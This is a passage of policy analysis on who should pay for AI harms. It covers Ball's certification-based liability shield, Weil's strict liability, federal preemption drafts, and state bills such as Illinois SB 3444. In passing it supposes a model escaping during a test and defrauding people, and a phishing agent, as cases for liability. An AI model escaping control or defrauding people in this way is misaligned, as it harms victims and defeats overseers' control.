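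Some opponents of frontier AI development have asked a court to intervene before harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, the *Claims Journal* reported that month. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence of the danger, they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

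An order to stop would avoid two of the main weaknesses of damages, because it would come before the harm and wouldn't depend on how much money the companies had. But the judge would have to decide how dangerous future models are without a specific failure to examine. Weil thinks regulators are badly placed to make that estimate, and a judge would have neither their technical staff nor their power to inspect the companies.

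## Contracts, private standards or no new liability rules

Some critics of lawsuits do not want a government regulator in their place. Dean Ball thinks that American tort law already reaches too far, and that applying it in full to AI would repeat an expensive mistake. He prefers contracts and private bodies that certify careful developers. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, wants Congress to stop the states from writing their own AI rules. A bill in Illinois would have excused developers from paying for the largest disasters.

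### How product injuries moved from contract to tort

Ball's history in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* begins in the nineteenth century, when contracts mostly determined who paid if a product injured its buyer. A buyer could also sue for negligence, but a court could dismiss the case if the buyer had contributed to the accident in any way.

This worked badly once people were buying cars and electrical appliances from large corporations on terms they couldn't negotiate. In the mid-twentieth century a group of judges and scholars, including Roger Traynor, William Prosser and Guido Calabresi, set out to make manufacturers pay for injuries. They expected companies to compete on safety and insure against the remaining accidents. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), Traynor wrote for California's supreme court that a seller was strictly liable for a defective car whatever its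 contract with the buyer said. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law guide judges, adopted strict liability for products the same year, and most states soon followed. Ball stresses that no legislature had voted for the change.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers the results of tort liability a failure. Premiums for medical malpractice insurance rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and towns that couldn't get insurance removed the diving boards from their swimming pools. According to Ball, the federal vaccine fund delivers an estimated 85% of damages to victims, whereas tort suits deliver only about half. He follows the writer Peter Huber in comparing tort suits to a casino, because a few plaintiffs win fortunes and most get nothing.

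Ball's main example is Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded Johnson $289 million, later reduced to $21 million on appeal, although the federal Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical unlikely to cause cancer. Ball finds it absurd that a jury can overrule the experts. But the experts disagreed with each other, because the World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

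The history is also weaker evidence against today's tort law. Ball acknowledges that later reforms, such as caps on punitive damages and stricter rules for scientific evidence, have made the system more predictable. Since the late 1990s, the Institute has advised courts to judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is much closer to a negligence standard. The studies of liability and innovation support his claims about the worst cases more strongly than his general conclusion.

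### Why Ball expects tort law to reshape AI

So far, most of this has not applied to software. In the second part of his essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball explains that software rarely causes physical injury directly, that nobody has settled what careful programming requires, and that users sign contracts disclaiming the developer's liability. He sees signs that these protections are weakening. For example, a federal appeals court let a suit go ahead against Snap over a feature that displayed how fast users were travelling, which the plaintiffs blamed for a car crash. Judges could extend strict liability to AI without legislation, as they did with products.

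Ball's deeper objection is that developers may have to pay for foreseeable harm, and they could probably foresee almost any misuse by their customers, since people use intelligence for everything they do. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. Nobody would sell the water if the owner had to pay for everything the drinkers later did. American law mostly protects telephone and electricity companies from suits over what their customers do, and Ball thinks AI will be just as fundamental.

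Ball adds that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. If a start-up carelessly builds an agent on Anthropic's model, the victims will probably sue Anthropic. Because so few cases reach a verdict, one jury without technical knowledge could decide the standard for the whole industry. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set American developers back months in their race with China.

The spring analogy is a good argument against making developers pay for every harm their models contribute to. It is a weaker argument against negligence, because the spring's owner would then be liable only if he sold the water carelessly, even if the drinkers' crimes were foreseeable. The comparison with telephones also has limits, because a telephone company can't stop a fraud without listening to its customers' calls, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse to help. Ball himself notes that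 the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

### Contracts and bystanders

Ball's first alternative is to return to contracts, with AI systems acting for the developer and the customer to negotiate who pays for which losses. A florist automating its paperwork might get millions of dollars in cover, while a hospital would get less generous terms. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers that took part would be immune from tort suits.

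The main reply is that many victims never signed a contract. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, a reader named Cullen argued that a bystander has no reason to accept any particular bargain with a developer, and that the terms he would accept depend on what he could win in court without one. If he can't sue a careless developer who injures him, he bears the loss, even though the developer could have prevented it much more easily. A second commenter was content to let contracts deal with harm to users, but thought the hard cases were harm to a stranger that the user couldn't foresee, and misuse by someone too poor to pay for the damage.

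Weil makes the same point about markets. Customers harmed by a product can switch to a competitor, but bystanders cannot, because they were not buying the product.

Suppose the florist's AI agent will do $100 of expected harm to strangers each year, and a $20 safeguard would prevent it. If strangers can't sue, the florist and the developer are $20 better off without the safeguard. Ball says their contract could promise to compensate strangers, but the promise would cost them money and benefit neither. They would include it only if a statute required it or if strangers could sue without it, so the strangers' protection would still come from outside the contract.

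Ball replied that AI safety advocates talk almost only about bystanders. He suspects that the cases contracts can't handle are fairly rare, and he wants to help ordinary businesses that don't know which risks they face today. He also said that contract and tort are compatible, and research casts serious doubt on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful at all.

He grants that his contracts, which are meant for everyday accidents, probably wouldn't cover catastrophic risks on their own, such as a pandemic that a drug company accidentally started while using an AI scientist. But he thinks liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent such disasters, because managers tend not to think about losses that extreme. He suggests collective insurance, as in the nuclear industry, or technical standards aimed narrowly at catastrophes. His position on catastrophes is therefore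 close to that of the critics who want safety standards in advance.

The same essay suggested protecting companies that follow their industry's best practices. Cullen objected that an industry shouldn't define its own duty of care, much as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*. But Cullen thought a version with public oversight looked much better.

### Certification in place of lawsuits

In April 2025 Ball proposed a version with public oversight, which would work as follows:

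1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards. Developers choose whether to join one, and the body certifies those that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
3. A certified developer is immune from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

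A developer could lose this protection in three ways. Its private body could withdraw the certificate if the developer stopped meeting the standards. A court could find that the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Or the commission could revoke the private body's licence, perhaps for ignoring violations, and every developer the body had certified would then lose protection.

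Under Ball's plan, the clinic whose records were destroyed by a criminal's computer worm would lose its suit against a certified developer that was merely careless. It could sue the criminal, who probably can't pay. Developers would still be liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped during a test and started defrauding people. A victim of Weil's phishing agent could presumably also sue, since the agent's user asked only for a profitable business and didn't misuse anything. The plan would therefore leave much of the danger from misaligned systems to tort law.

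Ball wants several private bodies to compete, an idea he takes from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient one. Ball's remedy is for developers certified by the same body to lose their protection together, which gives each a reason to avoid a body that also certifies reckless companies.

Whether the threat of revocation deters a developer from choosing a lenient body depends on how the expected loss compares with the savings. Suppose the most lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that another client causes a disaster and the commission revokes the body's licence. If losing protection would cost the developer $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year, less than the savings, so the developer chooses the lenient body. A commission might also hesitate to strip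 several leading developers of protection at once.

The timing of certification is another difficulty. California's Senate Bill 813 of 2025 resembled Ball's plan and was supported by Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes immunity for harm from AI models and applications certified by private bodies that the attorney general would designate. This was broader than Ball's protection, which covers only misuse. According to LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, developers could use the defence if the model was certified when the plaintiff was injured. Under that wording, withdrawing a certificate after a disaster would expose the developer to suits over later injuries but wouldn't help the people already hurt.

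### A reason to stop at the standard

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such a shield reduces a company's incentive to do more than the standard requires. In the next table, figures are in millions of dollars, and a developer without a certificate pays for all harm caused by misuse of its model.

| | Spending on safety | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if always liable | Developer's cost with the shield |
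|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the standard | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Meets the standard | 10 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Meets it and adds a safeguard | 15 | 40 | 55 | 55 | 15 |

The shield gives the developer a very strong reason to meet the standard, since doing so cuts its costs from 100 to 10. But the developer would then save nothing by spending 5 on the extra safeguard, even though the safeguard prevents 20 of harm. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer would add the safeguard if it expected a jury to find the omission careless.

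A private body could add the safeguard to its standard once somebody has invented it and shown that it helps, but a certified developer has little financial reason to invent it. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that safety practices would become fixed while understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage. They don't rule out conditional liability shields, but they oppose an unconditional one like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from suits over what their users post.

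Ball suggests a variation that partly answers this objection. Protection could end when an incident does more than, say, $500 million of damage or kills more than a certain number of people. Alternatively, above that limit courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. Either version would keep some of the incentive to prevent large disasters, though Ball notes that someone would have to estimate the damage before a lawsuit could begin.

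### Frazier's case for waiting

Frazier mainly objects to who makes the rules. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), he calls suits like the one against Character.AI "unquestionably warranted", but thinks it premature to make tort law the main way of regulating AI. People haven't yet settled what they expect of the technology, and judges without technical training could steer its development by accident. State attorneys general may lack the expertise to enforce new laws, and too few qualified independent auditors are available to check compliance.

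Frazier also fears that each of the fifty states will write its own rules. When he wrote, American legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them in the states, while developers sell the same model nationwide. Large companies have compliance departments to handle differing rules, but small ones don't. He therefore wants Congress to override the states.

Weil replies that strict liability sets no compliance rules, such as reporting requirements, that could differ from state to state. A company pays for the harm it does, so it has the same reason in every state to make its model safe.

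That is a good answer for compensatory damages under a pure strict liability rule. But Weil's full proposal includes compulsory insurance, and each state could require a different amount. States could also differ over punitive damages, which many states already cap. Even Rhode Island's two bills differed in which models they covered and whom they protected.

The more serious problem is that the incentive will be too weak if only a few states adopt strict liability. Suppose a $30 million safety measure would prevent $100 million of harm spread evenly across the country, and developers owe nothing for harm outside Rhode Island. About 0.3% of Americans live there, so the measure would save the developer only about $300,000 in damages. Weil accepts that there is an argument for a single federal liability rule, which would solve this problem and most of the problems Frazier raises, but he opposes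 a federal law that removes the states' rules and puts nothing in their place.

### Whether disagreement favours lawsuits

Frazier and Weil draw opposite conclusions from the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Weil argues that a regulator can't set a sensible standard until people agree on the size of the risk, whereas liability adjusts automatically as real injuries occur. An optimist and a pessimist could both support strict liability, because developers will pay almost nothing if the optimist is right.

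This holds for the clinic's suit under strict liability. The court has to determine who caused the damage and how much the clinic lost, but not whether AI might end civilisation.

Punitive damages for near misses are different, because the award depends on the jury's estimate of the catastrophic risk. Optimistic and pessimistic jurors would set very different awards, and they would have to choose between the same rival experts whose disagreement, Weil says, paralyses regulators. Compulsory insurance has the same difficulty, since somebody has to set the minimum coverage before any harm occurs.

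Weil's claim is therefore right about harms that developers can pay for, but not about the parts of his proposal meant to deal with catastrophes.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a budget bill. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that it would have stopped both states and cities from enforcing such rules. An article in The National Law Review defended the moratorium by arguing that states could still enforce their general consumer protection laws. By the same reasoning, it would have blocked a statute like Rhode Island's but probably not an ordinary negligence suit, so Weil exaggerates when he says it would have left no accountability.

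On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media* lists a podcast episode from the next day titled "The AI Moratorium Goes Down in Flames".

Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, reports that Senator Ted Cruz renewed the call for a moratorium that September. Lyons argues that the general principles of law are enough, and that special penalties for using AI would discourage its adoption and favour large companies over start-ups and charities. This argument opposes new liability rules but does not object to suing AI companies under existing ones.

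In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal legislation that would give every developer much of the protection Ball proposed, without requiring the certificate. The Fulcrum reports that the White House called for one national standard and said developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. States could still enforce their own laws protecting children, consumers and public safety.

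Several drafts in Congress have since combined federal duties with limits on the states:

- Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and for three years states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models".
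- A Senate draft that Mondaq describes would create broad new federal liability for developers and companies that use AI, while overriding state regulation.
- Senate negotiators were working on a bill in September, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports. It would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

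Pre-emption covers any federal law that displaces state law, so its effect on injured people depends on the details. A federal duty of care might protect them better than many states do if they could enforce it in court, but it would protect them less if only an agency could enforce it and they lost their state claims. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these drafts had become law by early December 2026.

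### State bills that would shield developers

California's SB 813 stalled in 2025. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a revised version would change the kind of legal protection companies received. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the 2026 version would create a state commission and designate independent organisations to audit AI systems. The legislature approved it on 31 August, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill as signed into law, but gives a date five days before that vote. Virginia has enacted a law on independent verification organisations, listed as HB 797 in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The law assigns the subject to a joint legislative commission and, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork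 grows in 2026* (2026), doesn't regulate high-risk systems directly.

The Illinois General Assembly considered a much larger liability shield in Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it, and had published a report on the model. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a human did it.

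The bill listed topics for the protocol, such as testing and computer security, but set no minimum level of safety. A developer could write an easy protocol, follow it, and be immune even if a jury would have found the developer careless. The developer could also skip the new documents for a model it reasonably expected to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated.

The next table compares this shield with Ball's in a case where criminals use a model to make a chemical weapon that contaminates a city's buildings but injures few people. The developer was careless but not grossly so, and it met the conditions of whichever scheme applied.

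| Rule | Can victims recover $400 million of damage from the developer? | Can they recover $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Yes | Yes |
| Ball's full protection | No | No |
| Ball's protection, ending at $500 million | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Yes | No |

Under SB 3444, a developer facing claims for $900 million would have been better off if its model had done another $100 million of damage. The shield would also have applied to many disasters whose damages large developers could afford to pay. For example, a developer might have $200 billion and a model with a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of harm. Under negligence, adopting a safety measure that courts treat as due care would save the developer $500 million in expected damages, but with the shield it would save nothing. Liability already gives companies too little reason to prevent a $5 trillion disaster, and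 the bill would have removed most of that reason.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil found it "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior said it set the bar very low, because it would be very hard to prove a developer had caused a disaster intentionally.

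The bill never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315. Dougherty (2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. SB 315 requires the largest developers to report on the risk that their models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.
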